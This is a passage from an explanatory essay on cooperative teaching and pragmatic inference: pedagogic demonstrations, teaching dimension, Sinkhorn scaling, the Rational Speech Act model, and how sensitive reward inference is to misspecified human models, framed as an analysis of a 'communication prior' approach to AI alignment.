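The two groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose any points. Teachers might make fewer detours if each step took effort or money. But in a simpler experiment, another 60 people walked to one of three goals. Those showing the way still tended to choose the route that revealed the goal earlier, even though arriving would have revealed it anyway.

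Ho and colleagues then gave the coloured-tile routes to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour what rewards they are after. The program assumes that the person is simply doing the task, yet it recovered the true values of the tiles more accurately from the "show" group. So a literal learner can benefit from a pedagogic teacher. Milli and Dragan (2019) reused these demonstrations in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* to study whether the learner would do even better by assuming that its teacher is pedagogic.

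### How few examples are enough

Learning theorists study a version of teaching without probabilities, in which each example either fits a concept or doesn't. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the concept that needs the most examples.

*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that amounts to a panel of 100 switches, of which at most one works. If a switch works, the teacher only has to show that one, but a literal learner has to see all 100 fail to learn that none works, so the teaching dimension is 100. A learner who assumes the teacher is helpful can conclude from a single dead switch that they are all dead, because the teacher would otherwise have shown the one that works.

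An earlier model by Balbach partly achieved this by having the learner count examples. One example is enough to teach which switch works, so a learner who sees two can conclude that none does. Zilles and colleagues had the learner also consider which examples the teacher picked. The teacher and learner both list the smallest teaching sets for every concept, replace them with smaller subsets that do not appear in any other concept's sets, and repeat until nothing changes. An example of a dead switch appears only in the set for "none works", so one such example is enough to teach that concept.

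In the line game with three squares, this method reduces the teaching dimension from three to two. "Left in, right out" then means that the line covers the left and middle squares, the same interpretation the probabilities were approaching.

The saving can be much larger. Suppose a rule fixes some digits in a string of zeros and ones, and the teacher gives 0100 and 0111 as strings that obey it. Most people would guess that the string has to begin with 01, because the teacher would have varied the first two digits if they didn't matter. For strings of ten digits, the teaching dimension is 1,024, because a teacher has to show every possible string to convey a rule that none of them obeys. Balbach's method needs at most 12 examples, and the method of Zilles and colleagues needs at most two.

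Ruling out a possible concept can make teaching harder. Suppose either one or two of five switches work. To convey that only the first works, the teacher has to show that all four others are broken, because any three of them could also be part of the message for a different switch. If it is also possible that none works, the teacher has to include the working switch as well. Showing a working switch together with a broken one then signals that only one works, so those two examples are enough. The same examples can therefore mean different things to people with different possibilities in mind, so the list of possible concepts has to be part of the common ground.

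### Teaching or a secret code

A teacher and learner can easily get by with even fewer examples if they number all the concepts and objects beforehand, so that the teacher can present object 7 to mean concept 7. The learner will always be right, but only because of this agreement, and a teacher who doesn't know it can't use the code. Learning theorists call this a coding trick or collusion, and it resembles the private codes that emerge from self-play.

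In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed a rule against such tricks, which requires the learner to reach the same answer even if someone adds more true examples to those the teacher chose. Zilles and colleagues think this rule is too strict. They suggest that a method should instead give equivalent results however people order the concepts and objects, and whichever labels they use. The numbering trick fails this test, and their own method passes. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes the probabilistic model similarly, as a way to turn one shared convention into a more effective one without the teacher and learner agreeing beforehand on what each example stands for.

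The stricter rule does point to a real weakness, however. Suppose a teacher has three exam scripts, one weak, one middling and one strong, and wants to show a learner where the pass mark is. Under the method of Zilles and colleagues, "the weak one fails" can mean that the other two pass, because a teacher with a higher pass mark would have picked a different script. "The strong one passes" can mean that the other two fail. If the teacher gives the first message and a bystander truthfully adds the second, the learner can no longer tell whether the middling script passes.

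Zilles and colleagues accept this because they think it is reasonable to assume that almost all the examples are there to help, for instance when a person is training a computer. That seems fair with one teacher and one learner. But with several teachers, a learner that relies on what was left out could become less accurate as it receives more true information.

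## Solving the mutual reasoning as a fixed point

In the line game, Shafto and colleagues applied a teacher's formula and a learner's formula in turn until the probabilities stopped changing. Yang and colleagues asked when this procedure works and how good the resulting code can be. In their version, called cooperative inference, the teacher and learner both follow Bayes' rule:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Z(d)

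P_teacher(d | h) = P_learner(h | d) × P(d) / Z(h)

Here h is a meaning and d is a message. P(h) is the learner's prior for each meaning, and P(d) is how often the teacher would use each message if the choice made no difference to the learner. Z(d) and Z(h) make the probabilities add up to 1.

The first equation requires the learner to know how the teacher picks messages, and the second requires the teacher to know how the learner interprets them. This is the same regress as in the headlights example, but two equations with two unknowns can have a solution. A pair of teaching and learning rules that satisfies both equations is called a fixed point.

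### Rescaling one table

If all meanings are equally likely and the teacher has no favourite messages, the priors cancel out. The first equation then rescales each row of the teacher's table to add up to 1, and the second does the same to each column of the learner's table. So we can look for a solution by rescaling the rows and columns of a single table in turn. This is called Sinkhorn scaling, and mathematicians have studied it for over sixty years.

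For the game with the triangle, the square and the circle, the table starts with a 1 wherever the message is true of the object and a 0 everywhere else. Rescaling the rows gives P0, the literal learner's table. Rescaling the columns of P0 gives a teacher who says "red" 60% of the time for the triangle but only 27% for the circle. Rescaling the rows again gives a learner who, on hearing "red", assigns the triangle a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.27), or 69%.

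| Round | "Red" means the triangle | "Not a pipe" means the square | Learner guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (literal) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The last column assumes a teacher who picks messages to suit the learner in that row.

All these numbers approach 1, so the process leads to the same perfect code as Wentworth's P1. Wentworth's ideal teacher reached it in one step because it never used a second-best message. This teacher uses second-best messages less and less but never stops completely, and the learner needs nearly a hundred rounds to become 99% sure that "red" means the triangle.

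The worse code, in which "round" and "red" both mean the circle, also satisfies the two equations, but scaling doesn't reach it as long as "red" starts out true of the triangle. As with Wentworth's formula, the literal starting point determines which code results.

### When the code can be perfect

Yang and colleagues measure the result by its cooperative index, which is the average chance that the learner recovers the teacher's meaning once the process has reached a fixed point. With n meanings, it is

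(1/n) × the sum over all h and d of P_learner(h | d) × P_teacher(d | h)

They proved a simple condition for an index of 1 when there are as many messages as meanings. In a complete pairing, every meaning has its own message, and each message is true of its meaning. If there is exactly one complete pairing, the index is 1, and if there are more, it is below 1. This is because scaling drives every entry to zero except those that belong to a complete pairing, so when there is only one such pairing, only its entries remain.

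The literal meanings in the three-object game rule out five of the six perfect codes, leaving only one complete pairing. Paul Revere's lanterns have two complete pairings, because either signal could stand for either route. Scaling leaves every entry in the lantern table at 1/2, so mutual reasoning alone cannot determine which signal stands for which route.

Franke's fruit sentences show that the same problem can arise even when messages have literal meanings. They allow three complete pairings. If we scale their table, "You may take an apple or a pear" has a 38% probability of meaning only the apple, 38% of meaning only the pear and 24% of meaning both. With endless reasoning, the learner guesses right 47% of the time, compared with 44% in the first round, but the normal interpretation of the sentence becomes the least likely one.

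A perfect code therefore requires messages that are definitely false of some meanings. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher who uses data points to convey whether a straight line or a curve describes them. The teacher could always choose points that gave an index of 1 when measurement errors had a maximum size, but not when the errors were normally distributed and so could be any size. Human feedback probably resembles the second case, since a person with a given wish could make almost any comment.

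### How long the calculation takes

In Yang and colleagues' smallest example, one message is true of both meanings and the other is true of only one. After k rounds, the learner's remaining doubt about the ambiguous message is 1/(2k), so it takes 50 rounds to reduce the doubt to 1%.

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that scaling always converges, even when the numbers of messages and meanings differ, provided that every message is true of something and every meaning has a true message. They also note that convergence is slower when the table contains true entries that belong to no complete pairing. In the three-object game, "red" for the circle is such an entry, and much of the computation goes into shrinking it toward zero.

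*Phase transition of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm* (He, 2025) shows a sharp boundary between fast and slow cases for square tables. If more than half of the entries in every row and column are at least some fixed fraction of the table's largest entry, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the table's size and of the accuracy required. When that share is below one half, some tables need ten times as many rounds for ten times the accuracy. Nearly all tables of random numbers are on the fast side.

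A table with exactly one complete pairing is never on the fast side, because it contains a message that is true of only one meaning. So this guarantee doesn't cover the games where mutual reasoning leads to a perfect code.

These results assume equal priors. *Dimension-Free Sinkhorn for Optimal Transport* (2026) shows how to turn a problem with unequal priors into one with equal priors on a larger table. Roughly, an object twice as likely as another can count as two identical objects.

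### The Rational Speech Act model

Linguists know this kind of calculation mainly through the Rational Speech Act model, or RSA. It starts with a literal learner L0 and then alternates between a teacher T and a learner L:

L0(h | d) ∝ P(h) if d is true of h, and 0 otherwise

T_k(d | h) ∝ exp(α × (log L_k−1(h | d) − C(d)))

L_k(h | d) ∝ T_k(d | h) × P(h)

C(d) is the cost of the message, such as its length, and the recursion depth k is the number of rounds. If all messages cost the same, the second line reduces to Shafto and colleagues' formula, in which the teacher picks a message with probability proportional to L_k−1(h | d)^α. A teacher trying to convey the circle to a literal learner says "round" 55% of the time when α is 1 and 93% of the time when α is 4.

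*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) splits the teacher's rule into three factors that correspond to Grice's expectations of a cooperative speaker. The message has to be true, and it should fit few other meanings and take little effort to produce. A higher α strengthens the second and third factors but doesn't affect the first, because a false message has zero probability whatever α is.

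*Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018) points out that RSA is exactly Sinkhorn scaling if α is 1, all meanings are equally likely and all messages take equal effort to produce. Its simulations used random tables with 10 to 50 objects and an equal number of messages, where each message had a 10% chance of being true of each object. More rounds always made the learner more accurate, but most of the improvement came in the first few.

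Accuracy increased further when the teacher and learner each kept only their two most likely options at every step. Keeping only one was slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues think this is because each side commits too early, often to a code that doesn't match the other's.

### Communication as a transport problem

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, found that the same calculation solves an eighteenth-century problem. The mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. In communication, the earth corresponds to the probability of the various meanings, which the teacher has to distribute among the messages.

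The cost of using message d for meaning h is −log P_learner(h | d), plus any expense of sending the message. It is zero if the learner is sure to understand, about 0.69 if the learner gives the right meaning a 50% probability, and infinite if the learner has ruled that meaning out. The best plan minimises

average cost − (1/λ) × entropy

where entropy measures how evenly the plan spreads its choices over the options. A high λ makes the entropy term small, so the plan sticks to the cheapest choices. That makes λ another measure of greediness. To find the best plan, one raises every entry of the literal table to the power λ and then applies Sinkhorn scaling. If the priors are unequal, the rows and columns have to add up to those priors instead of to 1.

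If λ is close to zero, all true messages count as about equally good, and the learner finds out little unless the truth of the messages alone determines the meaning. As λ grows, the plan concentrates on the complete pairing whose entries have the largest product, or on several pairings if they tie. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) adds that a sharper plan takes more rounds to calculate. In the three-object game, λ has no effect because every entry of the starting table is 0 or 1 and stays the same when raised to a power.

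Wang and colleagues used this framework to compare earlier models by how many rounds they calculate and how greedy they are. The table lists most of these models. Machine teaching picks the best training examples for a known learning program. Naive utility calculus describes how people infer each other's goals from the costs and rewards of their actions. The value alignment models from robotics describe robots that learn what people want.

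| Model | Rounds of scaling | Greediness λ | How the final choice is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning (Shafto and colleagues) | until nothing changes | fitted to data | in proportion |
| Cooperative inference (Yang and colleagues) | until nothing changes | 1 | in proportion |
| Machine teaching | 1 | not applicable | best option |
| Naive utility calculus | 1 | 1 | in proportion |
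| Rational Speech Act model | 1 or 2 | fitted to data | in proportion |
| Value alignment | 1 | fitted to data | best option |

Stopping after one round can make teaching much less reliable. In an example from Yang and colleagues, machine teaching succeeds only 61% of the time, while full cooperative inference would reach 100%. The 61% is the same 11 in 18 as for Wentworth's ideal teacher with a literal learner, because the two tables differ only in their labels.

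Wang and colleagues apply λ once, before the first round, whereas RSA applies α in every round. This difference matters only when there are several rounds and α is not 1.

### What greediness does over many rounds

Suppose one colour patch is greenish blue and another is bluish green. "Blue" fits the first patch four times as well as the second, and "green" fits the second four times as well as the first. Either word could describe either patch. The table shows how likely the learner is to think of the right patch when the teacher uses the better word.

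| Round of RSA | α = 0.9 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 78% | 80% | 84% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 88% |
| 3 | 73% | 80% | 92% |
| Limit | 50% | 80% | 100% |

Each round raises the odds to the power α, so odds of 4 to 1 shrink towards 1 to 1 if α is below 1 and grow without limit if it is above 1. If we set λ to 1.2 instead, the odds rise once, from 4 to about 5.3, and then stay there. This makes the learner 84% sure.

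Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, explained this behaviour by working out what the recursion maximises. Many researchers had assumed that it was the expected utility, which is the average of log L(h | d) minus the cost of the message. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that it is

G = H + α × expected utility

H is the entropy of the teacher's choice of message for a given meaning. It is zero if the teacher always uses the same message and highest if the teacher picks uniformly at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret it as saved effort, since choosing a message carefully takes more work than choosing one at random. No step of the recursion lowers G. The learner's steps never lower the expected utility either, but the teacher's steps can, because the teacher may give up some clarity for more entropy. In the column for α = 0.9, each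 round makes communication worse.

A short calculation shows why the boundary is at 1. Suppose there are K equally likely meanings and K messages, and no message carries a penalty. If the teacher picks messages at random, H is log K. The learner gives the right meaning a probability of 1/K, so the expected utility is −log K and G is (1 − α) × log K. With a perfect code, H and the expected utility are both zero, so G is zero. G is therefore higher for random messages when α is below 1, and higher for a perfect code when α is above 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that no other code gives a higher G than the better of these two.

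The proof assumes that every message fits every meaning at least slightly. If some messages are definitely false of some meanings, a teacher usually can't pick messages at random without saying something untrue. An α below 1 then leads to a code that is less clear than it could be, but still informative. Unequal message costs can also move the threshold.

An α above 1 doesn't guarantee a perfect code either, because the recursion can get stuck at a fixed point that isn't the best one. For example, if we start from the literal meanings of the fruit sentences, with equal priors and no costs, "You may take an apple or a pear" stays less likely to mean "both" than to mean either single fruit, however many rounds we calculate and however high we set α. Raising α helps only if the literal meanings already point towards the right code.

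### How deeply people reason

Vogel, Goméz Emilsson and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Reason Pragmatically with Cognitive Limitations*, tested 180 people online on a game with three faces. One had a hat and glasses, one had glasses and a moustache, and one had only a moustache. Each person received one word and had to guess which face the sender meant.

"Hat" fits only one face, and 95% of people chose it. "Moustache" fits two, but the sender could have described one of those as "glasses", so the better guess is the face with only a moustache, which 77% chose. "Glasses" also fits two faces, and both have another feature the sender could have named. The better guess is the face with glasses and a moustache, because "moustache" would still have fit two faces, while "hat" would have identified the other face uniquely. Only 52% chose it, about the rate expected from random guessing between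 the two faces with glasses.

If α is 1, one round of RSA predicts 67% correct for "moustache" and 60% for "glasses". Three rounds predict 78% and 75%, and with more rounds both approach 100%. So people did about as well as a three-round learner on the easier inference, but little better than a literal learner on the harder one.

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared RSA with these data at different depths. The fit improved for the first few rounds and then got worse. It was best after one round with α at 0.9, where the model's correlation with people's choices was 0.98. But a correlation over three words and three faces is a weak test, since people rarely choose a face that the word doesn't fit. They also tried a variant in which the teacher favours messages that it already uses often. Its correlation was 0.97, with α at 1.2 and a depth of five. The two models fit almost equally well, so these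 correlations don't show whether people reason for one round or five.

Vogel and colleagues proposed that people don't do this reasoning during the conversation. They trained two small neural networks, a teacher and a learner, with each producing training examples for the other. The trained learner then answered without recursion. It got 70% of the "glasses" problems right. That is better than people do, but much closer to their performance than a fully rational model's, which makes no mistakes after two rounds. This approach could also suit a machine learner, since it moves the most demanding computation to training.

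Full recursion looks better in an example from Wang and colleagues. Someone looks at three apples and says "Two of the apples are red." If "two" literally means "at least two", the sentence is also true when all three are red. Scaling until nothing changes gives every number its exact meaning and a cooperative index of 1, while stopping after one step gives an index of 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider the full calculation more consistent with how people understand numbers, but they don't report a measure of fit. People may also simply learn "two" as a word for exactly two, which would require no recursion. Wang and colleagues did plot people's answers for "Some of the apples are red", and both versions correctly predicted that "some" suggests "not all".

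Other experiments suggest that many people stop the mutual reasoning early. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which each person played one round. RSA predicted the learners' choices well, but so did a model of a literal learner that knew which objects people tend to refer to. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026) argues that this also explains why RSA did so well in the 2012 experiment by Frank and Goodman that made it popular. RSA's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with people's answers, but only one in twelve of the games required a learner to assume that the teacher was trying to be informative.

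People do better when they play for longer. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, gave each participant 66 rounds, including 12 easier and 12 harder inferences like those about the faces. On average, people got 77% of the easier ones and 57% of the harder ones right. The averages conceal large differences, since most individuals either guessed consistently at random or were consistently right. Franke and Degen estimated the proportions as follows:

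| What the learner assumes about the teacher | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the learner takes messages literally | 30% |
| The teacher picks any true message at random | 56% |
| The teacher picks messages to inform a literal learner | 14% |

Only the last group had a communication prior in the full sense, but the middle group solved the easier problems without one. A learner who expects random true messages will still think "moustache" more likely refers to the face with only a moustache, because a teacher describing that face would have to say "moustache" every time, while a teacher describing the other face would say it half the time.

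Duff and colleagues argue that this reflects people's effort more than their ability. In their model, people start with a simple strategy and try a more demanding one when the simple one keeps failing. As the model predicted, people who were more persistent at exploring strategies for themselves also did better in the game. That seems plausible, and it means one person's recursion depth can change during a conversation.

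It can also depend on the other person. *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* models a learner who isn't sure whether the teacher picks the best message or just any true one. Suppose the word is "glasses" and the learner is 80% confident that the teacher picks the best message. A teacher who means the face with the hat and glasses would then say "glasses" 10% of the time, and one who means the face with the glasses and moustache would say it 50% of the time. The learner should therefore be 83% sure that the teacher means the second face. If the learner is only 20% confident that the teacher picks the best message, that falls to 56%.

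The study's hypothesis was that people would trust adults in this way more than children. Mayn found in a dissertation that people take the same ambiguous message literally or read more into it, depending on how competent and cooperative they think the other person is.

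## How wrong the starting assumptions can be

No developer can give a learner an exact model of how people choose their messages. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, Wentworth argues that the learner may not need one. If its initial model of people is "close enough", it should still work out what the teacher meant.

A starting model could be "close enough" in two senses. Small errors might stay small, so that a learner with a slightly wrong model draws slightly wrong conclusions. Or the learner's reasoning might correct the errors, so that learners with different starting models all reach the right conclusion. Only the second is a basin of attraction in the strict sense. It would also be more useful, because developers would only have to get the starting model inside the basin.

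### A pinch and a dash

Suppose a recipe can ask for "a pinch" of salt, meaning a small amount, or "a dash", meaning a larger amount. The words barely differ in literal meaning, so a literal learner who reads "a pinch" gives the small amount a probability of 60%, and one who reads "a dash" gives the larger amount 60%.

As with the two colour patches, each round of RSA raises the odds to the power of the greediness α. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, which stay the same if α is 1. If α is 2, they rise to 2.25 to 1 after one round, about 5 to 1 after two and about 26 to 1 after three. The table shows how likely the learner thinks it is that "a pinch" means the small amount.

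| Round | α = 1, start at 0.60 | α = 2, start at 0.60 | α = 2, start at 0.51 | α = 2, start at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

With α at 2, the reasoning does remove errors. A learner who starts at 51% takes longer than one who starts at 60%, but both become certain of the same code. A learner who starts at 40% becomes equally certain of the opposite code, in which "a pinch" means the larger amount. The dividing line is 50%, so learners who start at 51% and 49% become certain of opposite codes.

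More reasoning will not reveal the mistake, because both codes have the same value of G, the quantity that the recursion maximises according to Zaslavsky and colleagues.

With α at 1, the mistake would hardly matter. If the teacher and learner both start at 60%, the learner picks the right amount 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If the learner starts at 40% instead, that falls to 48%. With α at 2 and many rounds, the learner is right 100% of the time when starting at 60% and 0% of the time when starting at 40%. The greediness that creates the basin also makes the learner fail completely when it starts just outside.

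The 100% also depends on the teacher reasoning the same way. Suppose the recipe writer never thought about it and uses "a pinch" for the small amount only 60% of the time. The learner will still become certain, and will be wrong 40% of the time.

### When some messages are definitely false

"A pinch" and "a dash" could each mean either amount, but in the game with the triangle, the square and the circle, some messages are false of some objects, which makes the right code much easier to reach. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that "red" describes the circle far better than the triangle, so when it hears "red" it gives the triangle a probability of only 10%. Scaling raises that probability to 36%, 56%, 68% and 75% over the next four rounds, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

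Because the game has only one complete pairing, any positive starting values in the cells that the literal meanings allow lead to the same code. The reasoning therefore removes errors without any extra greediness, and there is no threshold at which the code changes, as long as the learner knows which messages are false of which objects.

A greedier teacher model restores the advantage. The next table shows how high the learner's starting probability for the triangle on hearing "red" has to be if the rest of the learner's table is correct.

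| How the learner thinks the teacher picks | Starting probability needed |
|---|---|
| In proportion to how well each message works (α = 1) | anything above 0% |
| More greedily in every round (α = 2) | between 8% and 9% |
| Always the best message | more than 33% |

With α at 2, a learner who starts too low ends with the worse code, in which "round" and "red" both mean the circle. If the teacher always picks the best message, the calculation fails when "red" gives the triangle less than the 33% that "not a pipe" gives it. The teacher will then never say "red" for anything, so the learner has no way to interpret it.

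Wentworth had this kind of measurement in mind. He thought many approaches to alignment probably have a basin of attraction, but that this one at least offers a chance to model it explicitly. Researchers could use small games to test how sensitive the result is to errors in each part of the human model, and so learn where the basin is wide or narrow. In this game, it is very wide for errors about how well a true message fits, but not for errors about which messages could be true at all.

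### One wrong entry in the table

Wang and colleagues proved that the result of scaling changes continuously with the literal meanings and the priors. As the learner's table approaches the teacher's, the learner's code also approaches the teacher's, provided that a solution exists in each case. This supports the first meaning of "close enough", that small errors in the table lead to only small errors in the code, but it does not specify how small the errors in the table have to be.

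An example from Wang and colleagues shows how demanding this can be. There are three messages and three meanings, and the numbers give how well each message fits each meaning:

| | Meaning 1 | Meaning 2 | Meaning 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Message 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Message 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only complete pairing matches each message with the meaning of the same number, so scaling leads to a perfect code. Suppose the learner mistakenly thinks message 3 might occasionally stand for meaning 1, and puts 0.1 in that cell instead of 0. This creates a second complete pairing, in which message 1 stands for meaning 2, message 2 for meaning 3 and message 3 for meaning 1. Its entries multiply to 5 × 6 × 0.1 = 3, while those of the right pairing multiply to 1. The learner now leans towards the wrong pairing and understands the teacher only 41% of the time.

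The same calculation works for smaller errors:

| Learner's entry for message 3 and meaning 1 | Learner understands the teacher |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.01 | 60% |
| 0.0001 | 87% |
| 0.000001 | 97% |
| 0 | 100% |

The errors do eventually stay small, but an entry of one in a million still causes 3% of the messages to be misunderstood. A higher greediness λ makes the problem worse. An error of 0.1 reduces understanding to 32% when λ is 2 and toward zero as λ grows, because the teacher and learner disagree about which pairing has the largest product. In another example from the same work, two tables that each differ from a third by only 2% lead to completely different codes when λ is very large.

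These tables are built to show the problem. Wang and colleagues also simulated random errors, using tables of 100 messages and 100 meanings in which a few entries held most of the probability. They raised 3% of the entries in one player's table by up to the value of the table's largest entry, then compared full iteration with stopping after one step. Full iteration was more robust as the errors grew, and its advantage was greater in larger tables. In a separate test with more widespread errors, the damage grew as they increased λ from 0.1 to 40. Errors in the players' priors generally did less harm than errors in the table.

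Full iteration also makes it harmless for a teacher to assume the learner is literal when the learner has already reasoned for one round. Both versions of the learner are derived from the same table of literal meanings, so a teacher who iterates fully reaches the same plan for either.

If no entry is zero, the solution is also smooth, with no sudden bends. This lets a player estimate the new code without repeating the whole calculation, but only after finding out how the other player's table differs. In the simulations, this worked very well for errors in the table and only modestly for errors in the priors.

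The results for random errors are encouraging, but they may not carry over to people. A developer who misunderstands how people give feedback will probably get many entries wrong in the same direction.

### Slightly wrong models of what people want

Researchers have studied the same question for reward inference, where a learner uses a person's behavior to infer what they want. The people in this research are mostly literal teachers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward.

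In the worst case, a slightly wrong model of a person can lead a learner to badly misjudge what that person wants. Hong and colleagues proved this for any task with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to push a lever, and for any human model and any record of what someone did. There is always a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

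The proof gives this person a peculiar habit at exactly the recorded lever positions. A tall, thin spike in the probability of pushing the lever exactly 41.37% of the way hardly affects the person's behaviour overall, but every recorded position has such a spike. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist. That seems right, since people's habits don't depend on which of their actions a learner happens to record.

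They also proved a more reassuring result for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the model's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes as the assumed reward moves away from the one that fits best. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

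The result requires, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive to the person or the model, raising it further doesn't make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Hong and colleagues note that even some simple navigation tasks break this rule.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues give a formula for people who are more short-sighted than the model assumes, meaning that they have a lower discount factor, which is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. If a person has four actions, rewards are at most 1, and the person's discount factor is 0.95 instead of the assumed 0.99, the formula only guarantees that D is at most 640. But a D of 3 already means that the model typically assigns the person's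 actions about a twentieth of their true probability.

Their experiments had better results than the formula guarantees. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the world works or were still learning, in small mazes and a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the model of the person. It also shrank steadily as they made the model more like the recorded play of ten real people. In each task, though, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the location of the landing pad. Describing what people want takes far more than one number, so there are more ways for a small error to go unnoticed.

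### Why the theory looks worse than the experiments

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, dropped the assumption that the data fit only one reward. They treat two rewards as close if they rank possible ways of behaving in nearly the same order. They proved that for any continuous human model, meaning one in which a slight change in what people want changes what they do only slightly, small errors about behaviour can lead to an inferred reward that is not close to the true one.

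Suppose one person chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time and another does so 49.9% of the time. They behave almost identically but rank the drinks in opposite orders, so a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. This mistake does little harm, because someone who barely prefers tea will hardly mind getting coffee.

Skalse and Abate's result about discounting is harder to dismiss. They proved that however small the learner's error about a person's discount factor, there are rewards for which its conclusion is almost unrelated to the truth. The same is true of errors about what the person's actions lead to. As an example of a discounting error, suppose an offer takes away 99 points now and gives back 100 one step later. A person with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent to it, since 0.99 × 100 = 99. A learner that assumes the factor is 0.98 values the offer at minus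 1, so it explains the person's indifference by inferring some other benefit worth 1 point. If the stakes are a thousand times larger, that imaginary benefit is worth 1,000 points.

Hong and colleagues exclude cases like this by capping the rewards and assuming that different rewards produce noticeably different behaviour, so the two results don't contradict each other. They differ in which rewards a learner should take seriously. If the learner starts with the assumption that enormous hidden benefits are implausible, the worst cases matter much less, but its conclusions then depend on that assumption being correct.

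Some errors are harmless even on the stricter standard. In the usual model of noisy choices, a wrong estimate of how random people's choices are scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. More generally, Skalse and Abate showed that this model is robust to an error exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for a slightly different reward.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar condition. It limits the loss when a person is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, or acts with more or less randomness than expected. The inferred reward then eventually works about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour would. But this result covers only people whose mistakes look like the pursuit of a nearby goal.

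### The kind of error matters

Many human errors aren't random. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners who knew what kind of irrationality a person had with learners who always assumed random mistakes. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks no more than four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away to consider. A learner who expects only random mistakes concludes that the small reward can't be much worse than the large one.

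Comparisons can be fragile too, especially when preferences are nearly unanimous. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, examined the standard formula for comparisons, which combines preferences by multiplying odds. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 99% of the time, and C to B equally often. The formula predicts that they will choose A over C half the time. If the first figure is really 99.9%, the prediction rises to 91%. A developer would need thousands of comparisons to reliably tell 99% from 99.9%.

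What a learner can infer about a person's preferences also depends on what it assumes about the person's errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the learner knows only that the viewer's choices will, on average, approach the best possible, it can learn to recommend thrillers by copying the viewer's last choice. But no method can always find out how much the viewer likes the other genres. If the learner can also assume that the viewer's choices will come to follow the usual noisy pattern, it can infer those preferences as well.

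A learner may be able to correct for mistakes that people don't notice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an evaluator who misses a security flaw in computer code. Several rewards may fit the evaluator's feedback equally well, but a learner that knows what the evaluator believes about the code can sometimes still identify the right one. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that is biased only in some cases. If something flags those cases, the learner can concentrate its questions there. The number of questions it needs depends on how common the cases are and how strongly they affect the feedback.

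Developers could also avoid choosing a human model. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a system on examples of behaviour for which they already know the reward, so that it learns directly what different kinds of behaviour indicate about the reward. With enough data, the system makes the best possible inference even from clumsy demonstrations or gestures, provided people behave the same way during training and afterwards. Teachers who adapt their messages to the learner will violate this condition, because they change their behaviour as they find out how the system responds.

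### Starting inside the basin

In the comments on his post, Wentworth acknowledged a drawback of letting the learner revise everything, even its own code. A learner with no fixed assumptions has nothing to fall back on if its reasoning goes wrong, so it has to start inside the basin.

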